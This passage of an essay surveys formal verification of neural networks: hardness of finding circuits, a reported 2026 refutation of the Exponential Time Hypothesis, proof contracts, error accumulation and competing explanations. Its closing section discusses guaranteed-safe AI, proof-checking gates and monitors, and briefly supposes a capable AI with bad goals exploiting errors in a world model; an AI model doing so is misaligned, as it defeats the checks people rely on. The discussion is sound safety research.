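Limiting networks to a few layers doesn't solve the problem. To study such restrictions, complexity theorists ask whether a problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that an algorithm can solve it in time $f(k)\,n^c$, where $n$ is the size of the problem, $k$ is a quantity that stays small in practice, and the power $c$ does not depend on $k$. The function $f$ can grow very fast, but keeping $k$ out of the exponent of $n$ still matters. If $n$ is 1,000 and $k$ is 20, then $2^k n$ is about a billion, while $n^k$ is $10^{60}$.

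Adolfi and colleagues studied the case where the depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and bias, and the size of the requested circuit are all small. Finding the circuit is still W[1]-hard, which means that a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for Clique, the problem of finding $k$ points in a graph that are all connected to each other. Nobody knows of such an algorithm for Clique. The hidden layers can still be wide in these results, which is enough to make the search hard.

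Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest doesn't help much either. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. This holds even if the algorithm may fail on a few inputs or need only succeed with high probability. These results don't rule out a much weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size.

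The main exception, at least for a single input, is the quasi-minimal circuit, which Hadad and colleagues find by binary search. The search needs only about 20 runs for a million neurons, but it identifies just one neuron that the circuit needs, and thousands of the others may be removable. Adolfi and colleagues report the same limitation in a popular search method that removes one component at a time. Because that method runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones.

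Checking for backup pathways is also manageable if there are only a few candidate neurons. For a single input and a group of 20 neurons, testing whether any combination of them can be removed without changing the output takes at most about a million runs, however large the rest of the network is. This test would not find a backup outside the group.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The results above apply to the hardest networks of a given size, such as those constructed to encode 3-SAT problems. Trained networks might be much easier. For example, compiling a single neuron into logic is NP-hard, but researchers have done it for neurons with 256 inputs by rounding the weights. Verifiers have also proved or disproved every competition problem about a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change, so few neurons could switch between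 active and inactive.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. But they think the evidence so far suggests they don't, since existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That evidence seems to me weaker than it sounds, because a poor search method can fail on an easy problem.

A system's structure can change how hard it is to audit. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows this for a related question, which is when we can remove an input from a fixed system so that the remaining inputs still determine its decision. If the system is an arbitrary Boolean circuit, checking a single removal is coNP-complete, even with only two possible decisions.

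For a decision tree, the same check is easy. Simas audited a tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion inputs. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs that all get the same prediction. To test whether blocks can be removed, the audit compares pairs of leaves with different predictions. If the boxes of any pair overlap on every remaining block, the removal fails because two inputs with different predictions have become identical. A tree with 100 leaves would have at most 4,950 pairs to compare. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, but 15 were needed across all possible inputs.

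Simas's results are about inputs, but they can also be applied to hidden layers, because one layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. There is exactly one smallest set of inputs to keep if every combination of input values can occur. When some combinations never occur, there can be several minimal sets, and deciding whether any of them is within a given size limit is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for systems described by circuits. Hadad and colleagues' theorem about subset-minimal circuits relies on a similar assumption that activations can be combined freely, which is rarely true in hidden layers.

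### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP are different, NP-complete problems might not take exponential time. In a survey of lower bounds, Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh point out that P ≠ NP does not rule out a 3-SAT algorithm that takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$. For $n = 1{,}000$ variables, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

Sharper bounds rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cn}$ on the hardest problems with $n$ variables. Together with the construction above and a standard method for reducing the number of conditions in a 3-SAT problem, ETH implies that verifying a network with $k$ undecided neurons takes time exponential in $k$ in the worst case.

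In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow describes the OpenAI result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the algorithm counts the solutions of a problem with $n$ variables in time $2^{O(s)}$, where

$$s = \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\cdot n.$$

The fraction shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts solutions. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By late November, Cook (2026) had pointed to a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

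In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The conditions $A \vee B$ and $B \vee C$ have five joint solutions, but we can't count the solutions to each condition separately because they share B. If we replace B in the second condition with the mixture $(1-T)B + TC$, the count becomes a sum of numerical scores equal to $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$, the second condition contains only C, so the problem splits into two parts with three solutions and one solution, and the sum is $3 \times 1 = 3$. From that value and the slope of −2, we can follow the line back to $T = 0$ and recover the true count of 5. For larger problems the line becomes a curve, and most of the difficulty lies in computing its slopes efficiently.

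The reductions still hold despite the refutation, so a fast verifier would still solve 3-SAT. P versus NP also remains open. But the claim that verification takes time exponential in $k$ is now unsupported.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. In one equivalent form, the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict this. Together with the construction above, the hypothesis rules out a general verifier that takes time $2^{k^{0.99}}$ for $k$ undecided neurons. For a million undecided neurons, $k^{0.99}$ is still about 870,000, so the theoretical outlook changes little.

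Another, more direct reason to doubt that the new algorithms will give a faster general verifier is that translating a problem into 3-SAT can create too many variables. Fortnow notes that, for this reason, the algorithms do not improve on existing methods for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list to reach a total $T$. Even a modest increase in variables can cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected set of points, where a natural translation needs about $n \log n$ variables.

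ReLU networks can encode Subset Sum with hardly any extra neurons. Give each number $a_i$ an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, keep the penalty for values in between, and add

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i a_ix_i - T\Big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(T - \sum_i a_ix_i\Big),$$

which is 0 only when the chosen numbers add up to $T$. A list of $n$ numbers takes $n + 2$ neurons. The best algorithms for Subset Sum take time of roughly $2^{n/2}$, so a verifier with a subexponential running time in the number of neurons would be a further breakthrough.

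### The evidence behind W[1]-hardness

The results about shallow networks and small circuits assume that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. ETH used to be an important argument for this assumption because it implies that Clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm, as Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum explain in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*. But ETH is false, so it no longer supports the assumption.

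The assumption itself may well be true. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses it to recover many bounds that once depended on ETH. Molter also traces what the new algorithms imply. One version of ETH is equivalent to the class M[1] containing problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. The new algorithms refute that version, so every problem in M[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. But M[1] lies inside W[1], and no known argument extends the result to Clique.

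Another argument for the assumption resembles Gasarch's argument about NP. The assumption is equivalent to a hypothesis in the lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* about programs that may choose between many next steps. The hypothesis is that no fixed-parameter algorithm can tell whether some sequence of choices makes such a program stop within $k$ steps. It is hard to see how an algorithm could do this for every possible program without trying the sequences.

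Researchers still treat W[1]-hardness as evidence of difficulty. Siam's *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (November 2026) used it this way for the problem of finding a few variables in a logical formula whose values, however they are set, leave a formula that is easy to solve. Even so, the results about depth and circuit size now have weaker support than the NP-completeness results, which never depended on ETH.

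### No faster solvers yet

The new algorithms are useless in practice because they are faster only on impossibly large problems. Dias and Lima calculated that if the hidden constant in OpenAI's general bound were 3, the algorithm would beat trying every assignment only above about $10^{126}$ variables. They also worked out the constants in the proof of OpenAI's sharper bound, which applies to problems with a limited number of conditions per variable. That bound guarantees a speed-up only when the variables and conditions add up to a total that takes more than a billion binary digits to write.

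The algorithm could help most with networks of logic gates, since each gate adds only one variable and at most four conditions. The largest such network described earlier has 61 million gates, which gives roughly 300 million variables and conditions in total, a number with 29 binary digits.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best existing ones instead of with brute force. Majdoddin estimates that, after several improvements, it would beat them on general 3-SAT only above $2^{8.6\cdot10^9}$ variables. Better constants won't be enough to fix this because, by Majdoddin's analysis, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

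### Computation and labour

A proof takes human labour as well as computation, because somebody has to find the argument and write it in a form that a computer can check. AI is now greatly reducing this labour. Anthropic reports that an internal model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, wrote the machine-checked proof in 24 days.

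Cheaper labour doesn't reduce the number of cases a solver has to examine. Twenty undecided neurons can produce a million cases, which is more than the 600,000 lines in 15,000 pages at 40 lines per page.

AI could still save computation by finding better arguments. The compact proofs did this for small transformers, but people had to work out the mechanisms by hand. However, if NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists expect, some true claims about ReLU networks have no polynomial-length proof in any proof system.

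AI has already saved labour in building verification tools for neural networks, such as Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition. But Vibecheck still has to do the computation for each network. Compact proofs would be a promising next use of AI, because agents could formalise the argument for a network design once, and researchers could then rerun the resulting program on each new set of weights.

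## Combining proofs about parts into claims about a whole network

If we could split 100 undecided neurons into ten groups of ten and prove something about each group separately, a solver would have to check at most $10 \times 2^{10}$ cases, or about 10,000, instead of $10^{30}$. But this helps only if the ten results together imply something about the whole network.

### Circuits built from verified neurons

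Proofs about parts are easiest to combine when someone designed the parts. In *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq*, Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues (2025) studied circuits of spiking neurons, which are simplified models of brain cells that communicate in pulses. Rocq is a proof-checking program similar to Lean.

Time passes in steps. Each neuron has weights $w_i$ between −1 and 1, a positive threshold $\tau$, and a leak factor $r$ between 0 and 1. Its inputs $x_i(t)$ are 0 or 1. The neuron's potential starts at 0 and changes according to

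$$p(t) = \begin{cases} \sum_i w_i x_i(t) & \text{if } p(t-1) \ge \tau \\ \sum_i w_i x_i(t) + r\,p(t-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The neuron fires (outputs 1) when $p(t)$ reaches the threshold $\tau$, that is, when $p(t) \ge \tau$, and outputs 0 otherwise. The potential resets to 0 after the neuron fires. If the neuron doesn't fire, a fraction $r$ of the potential, called the leak factor, carries over to the next step. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.8 and a single input of weight 0.6 that is always 1 has a potential of 0.6 at the first step and $0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08$ at the second, so it fires at every second step.

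One theorem is about a neuron with a single input whose weight is at least $\tau$. For every input sequence,

$$\text{output}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = (0, x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

The neuron copies its input with a delay of one step. The proof is by induction on the length of the input sequence. With no input, the output is only the initial 0. When another input arrives, no potential remains from earlier steps. If the neuron has just fired, its potential is cleared, and if it hasn't, the last input was 0 and the potential was already 0. The new potential is therefore either $w$ or 0, and the neuron fires exactly when the new input is 1.

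This proof covers sequences of any length. Earlier work on the same circuits used model checkers, which could prove properties only for given ranges of parameters and not for inputs of arbitrary length.

Now connect several such neurons in a chain and number them from 0. If every weight along the chain reaches the threshold of the neuron it feeds, neuron $k$ outputs

$$(\underbrace{0, \dots, 0}_{k+1}, x_1, \dots, x_{n-k}) \quad \text{for } k \le n.$$

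For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, neuron 2 outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The proof applies the single-neuron theorem to each neuron in the chain, so it doesn't need to analyse their potentials again. The only input to neuron $k+1$ is the output of neuron $k$, so each neuron adds one step of delay.

The chain is one of seven small circuits that Bahrami and colleagues call archetypes:

| Archetype | Wiring | Proved behaviour, under conditions on the weights |
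|---|---|---|
| Simple series | Each neuron excites the next | The last neuron copies the input with a delay |
| Series with multiple outputs | The same, but every neuron is an output | Each neuron adds one step of delay |
| Parallel composition | One neuron excites several others | The others copy the input with a delay of two steps |
| Positive loop | Two neurons excite each other | Two 1s in a row make both fire forever, while a single 1 makes them alternate |
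| Negative loop | The first excites the second, which inhibits the first | With constant input, each repeatedly fires for two steps and rests for two |
| Inhibition | One neuron inhibits another | None so far |
| Contralateral inhibition | Two neurons inhibit each other | With constant input, one keeps firing and the other stops after one spike |

Bahrami and colleagues also proved that their single-neuron results hold for a neuron inside any circuit, so the chain proof can reuse them. They haven't yet published a way to combine whole archetypes, but they say they are working on two approaches. One connects an output of one circuit to an input of another, and the other replaces a single neuron with an entire circuit.

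These circuits differ from learned networks in two ways that matter for combining proofs. First, Bahrami and colleagues specify the wiring and the conditions on the weights, and their theorems cover all weights that meet those conditions. In a trained network, the weights are already set and may not meet any convenient conditions. Second, a neuron in an ordinary language model takes thousands of inputs, so the theorem about single-input neurons doesn't apply to it.

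Second, a spike is exactly 0 or 1, so each neuron in the chain receives the kind of input the theorem assumes. A ReLU neuron, by contrast, outputs a number that may be slightly wrong, and that error enters the next neuron's input.

### Contracts between components

A contract for a component states an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. If each component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, we can combine the contracts without looking inside the components again.

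For example, let the first component be the exclusive-or network from the section on solvers, and let the second be a single neuron that reads its output:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y + x_3 - 1).$$

We have already proved a contract for each:

- If $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so does $y$.
- If $y$ and $x_3$ lie between 0 and 1, $z$ never exceeds the smaller of them.

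Together, they prove that $z$ never exceeds $x_3$ when all three inputs lie between 0 and 1. If somebody retrains the first component, only its contract needs a new proof.

The first guarantee has to be tight enough to prove the claim about $z$. Interval arithmetic showed only that $y$ lies between −2 and 2. If $y$ were 2 and $x_3$ were 0.5, $z$ would be 1.5, so we could not prove the claim from this looser guarantee, even though the claim is true.

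A guarantee can also leave out something that the next component needs. Suppose the second component is another exclusive-or network, which reads $y$ and $x_2$. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, it returns $x_1$, because the two uses of $x_2$ cancel. A guarantee that $y$ is 0 or 1 is too weak to prove this. The contract would have to state that $y$ is the exclusive or of $x_1$ and $x_2$. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which facts the later layers rely on, and a contract that included every fact would be as complicated as the component.

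Loops add the risk of a circular argument. In the positive loop, each neuron's behaviour depends on the other's. Bahrami and colleagues avoid this by induction over time, which works because each neuron responds only to what the other did at the previous step. A claim about a language model's whole answer would need a similar argument, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input.

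In transformers, all the heads and MLP blocks add their results to the same residual stream, so a contract between two of them must also limit what the others add to it. Otherwise a redundant pathway could produce the behaviour that the contract was supposed to exclude.

### How errors accumulate

Contracts for trained networks usually have to allow some error. Suppose we replace each layer with a simpler description that is accurate to within $d$. Suppose also that each layer increases an error in its input by a factor of at most $L$, called the gain. If $e_n$ is the largest possible error after $n$ layers, then

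$$e_1 = d, \qquad e_n = L\,e_{n-1} + d.$$

Each layer amplifies the error it receives and adds its own. Expanding this gives

$$e_n = d\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) = d\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1},$$

or $nd$ when $L = 1$. With an error of 0.01 per layer and 12 layers, the gain makes an enormous difference:

| Gain $L$ | Largest error after 12 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 2.57 |
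| 2 | 40.95 |

Gains above 1 are hard to avoid in a transformer because each block adds its output to its input. If the block's own calculation has a gain of 0.5, the sum can have a gain of 1.5.

We can also use the formula to work out how accurate each layer's description must be. To keep the final error below 1 with 12 layers and a gain of 2, each description must be accurate to within $1/4095$, or about 0.00024. With 24 layers, the allowed error per layer falls to about 0.00000006.

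The formula assumes that every layer's error has the worst possible size and direction. Errors in real networks often partly cancel, but the structureless errors that limited the compact proofs also make this hard to prove.

A threshold can stop errors from growing. The neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 fires when its sum reaches 0.52. On inputs of 0 and 1, the sums closest to that threshold are 0.10 and 0.95. If each input is off by at most $e$, the sum is off by at most $3.15e$. As long as $e$ is below about 0.133, the sum stays on the correct side of the threshold and the output is exactly right. A network of such neurons could therefore have any number of layers without accumulating error. This is one reason that proofs about spiking neurons and logic gates combine well.

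### Testing an explanation step by step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) count how often an explanation fails rather than how large its errors are. This is the published version of the 2-SAT transformer work mentioned earlier, and it sets out the axioms in full.

The explanation is a program whose steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$ correspond to the network's steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The network works with vectors and the program with symbols, so two translations are necessary. After step $i$, the function $\alpha_i$ turns the network's activations into symbols, and $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into activations. Let $T_i(x)$ be the network's state after its first $i$ steps, and $H_i$ the program's first $i$ steps. The first two axioms require that

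$$\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(\alpha_0(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x))),$$

each with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ for a random input $x$. The first equation runs the program from the start, so it includes any mistakes from earlier steps. The second gives each step of the program the correct input from the network, so it tests that step alone.

The other two axioms are about the network's final answer. One replaces the network's first $i$ steps with the program's, translates the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network on them. The other replaces only step $i$. In both cases, the answer must stay the same with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

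Tests of single steps give only a weak guarantee for the whole program. If each step fails on at most 1% of inputs, the failures could all occur on different inputs, so after 100 steps the program might be wrong every time. Even if the failures were independent, the program would be right only about 37% of the time. For the axioms about the final answer, no such bound holds without further assumptions.

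2-SAT is the version of 3-SAT in which each condition, or clause, joins only two variables or negations. The transformer reads formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it is right on 99.76% of test formulas. The explanation has three steps:

1. The first layer reads the formula and identifies its clauses.
2. The neurons in the second layer check whether particular assignments satisfy the formula. Only 34 of the 512 neurons matter. One of them, for example, fires when the formula is true with the first variable true and the other four false.
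3. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the model can afford to check them all. Palumbo and colleagues described each neuron with a small decision tree and estimated how often each requirement fails. These are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals:

| Requirement | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
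| Same symbols, running the program from the start | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Same symbols, testing this step alone | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Same answer after replacing all steps so far | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Same answer after replacing this step alone | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The explanation misdescribes at least one of the 34 neurons for about 18% of formulas, but this rarely changes the final answer. A simpler set of descriptions, which allows neurons to be combinations of assignments joined only by OR, misdescribes the neurons for 30.9% of formulas, but its final answer differs from the model's only 0.3% of the time. Comparing only the answers would therefore favor the explanation that describes the neurons less accurately.

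The translation back into activations also helps the explanation match the network's answers. A neuron counts as active if its activation is above 0.5, but $\gamma_2$ gives every active neuron an activation of 2. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps changed the answer for about 25% of formulas. The real neurons often have lower activations, which probably have to add up to make the total high enough. The OR in step 3 leaves out this combined effect.

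To test how mistakes spread, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses from step 1 with random ones. About 9.5% of formulas then had a wrong clause. The tests of steps 2 and 3 alone gave the same results as before, because they take their inputs from the network, not the faulty step. But when the whole program ran from the start, its final error rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. This is much less than the worst case, because a wrong clause often leaves the answer unchanged.

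These error rates are only estimates, but for the first layer's attention, Palumbo and colleagues calculated bounds that hold for every formula. An attention score in this layer depends only on two tokens and their positions, so it can be split into four small tables. They used the lowest and highest entries to show that the last token gives every token between 2.1% and 2.9% of its attention, compared with 2.4% for an equal split. These bounds cover up to $10^{20}$ formulas without running the model on any of them.

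Checking the axioms can miss errors when a network has redundant pathways. If the explanation is wrong about two components that do the same job, replacing either one alone seems harmless, and we would have to replace both at once to find the mistake. Palumbo and colleagues drafted an axiom that covers every combination of replacements, but they acknowledge that nobody can check it efficiently in its current form.

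### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether data determine a model's parameters uniquely.

Researchers trained a network to compute exclusive or. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. In one search, they tried every circuit and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate.

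The neuron $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ from the network above can be read in two ways. When each input is 0 or 1, it outputs 0, 1 or 2, so it computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5. Only the OR reading works in that network, because if $h_1$ and $h_2$ were both AND, they would have the same values for inputs $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ and could not determine the final answer. In larger networks, the later neurons are often compatible with several readings.

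The search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

In a second search, Méloux and colleagues started from two algorithms. One computes "A or B, but not both" directly, while the other checks separately for "A and not B" and "B and not A". For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced an intermediate result in the algorithm's run on one input with the result from another input, did the same with the corresponding neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 different assignments of intermediate results to neurons.

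The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the first kind of search, and from 8 to about 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

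These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the explanations are almost the same. For one circuit, the first two readings on the list differ only in the last gate, which is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other. The two gates give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens in that circuit. Other readings on the list do conflict. In the first reading, one neuron computes "not both" and another computes "neither", but in the thirteenth these two functions are swapped.

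*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found another case where explanations look more different than they are. Circuits for copying rare words had different connections from circuits for copying common ones, but most of those connections worked equally well for both. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to use two distinct rules, which the tests distinguished.

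Redundancy also affects claims about groups of neurons in language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. In three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the right one ("Scar") for 28 of 32 questions.

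A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the Lion King question. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

The subsets also allow a direct test of whether effects add up. The sum of the individual neurons' effects predicted a subset's effect fairly well but typically overestimated it, with the real effect about 20% smaller than the sum.

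If several explanations provably give the network's output on the whole domain, any of them can predict it there, but they can disagree about what happens outside the domain or after somebody removes a neuron. To combine proofs, we must also interpret each neuron consistently. A contract that describes a neuron as computing "neither" can't support a later contract that assumes "not both", even if each description belongs to a valid explanation of the whole network.

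### Can proofs support claims about safety?

Researchers disagree about how much it would contribute to safety if somebody overcame all these problems and proved a property of an entire network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the model.

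The argument for this approach is that a proof, unlike a test, rules out every exception in its domain, so neither an attacker nor a capable AI system with bad goals can find one there. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

Advocates also argue that AI systems could take on the difficult work of producing proofs. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI system write the proof and rely only on a small, well-understood checker. AI systems' recent success with very long formal proofs makes this more plausible. The proof could also be about something other than a neural network. The AI system could write an ordinary program to do the task, or a verified gate could block any of the system's actions that lack a proof of safety. Either approach would avoid polysemantic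 neurons, accumulating errors and competing explanations.

The main objection is that nobody has the necessary specification of the outside world. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* stresses that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical world. For example, if a gate must block orders for dangerous DNA, a list of known pathogens is easy to specify, but it doesn't include new ones. To cover those, the specification would have to determine from a DNA sequence what an organism would do in a human body, and no one knows how to write such a specification.

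The world is one more component with a contract, but we cannot prove that contract and can only support it with observations. The conclusion about safety is therefore no more certain than the evidence for the world model. A capable system might also find and exploit errors in that model, much as the adversarial networks of Szász and colleagues exploited the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic.

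Advocates can reply that proofs about aircraft collision avoidance also rely on a description of the world, and they are still useful. A cautious model can allow for a wide range of possibilities, and its assumptions are written down, so people can monitor them and switch the system off when one fails. This works well for aircraft, whose motion depends on a few measurable quantities and well-understood physics. The argument is much less convincing for a system that talks to millions of people, because there is no comparable model of how they will respond.

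I think the objection succeeds against a general guarantee that an AI system will not cause harm, but not against narrower guarantees. A developer could prove, for example, that a monitor raises an alarm whenever the activation of a certain group of neurons exceeds a threshold. This specification refers only to the network, so it needs no model of the world. But the proof would not show that those neurons become active when somebody asks for help with a pathogen. The developer would need other evidence for that.
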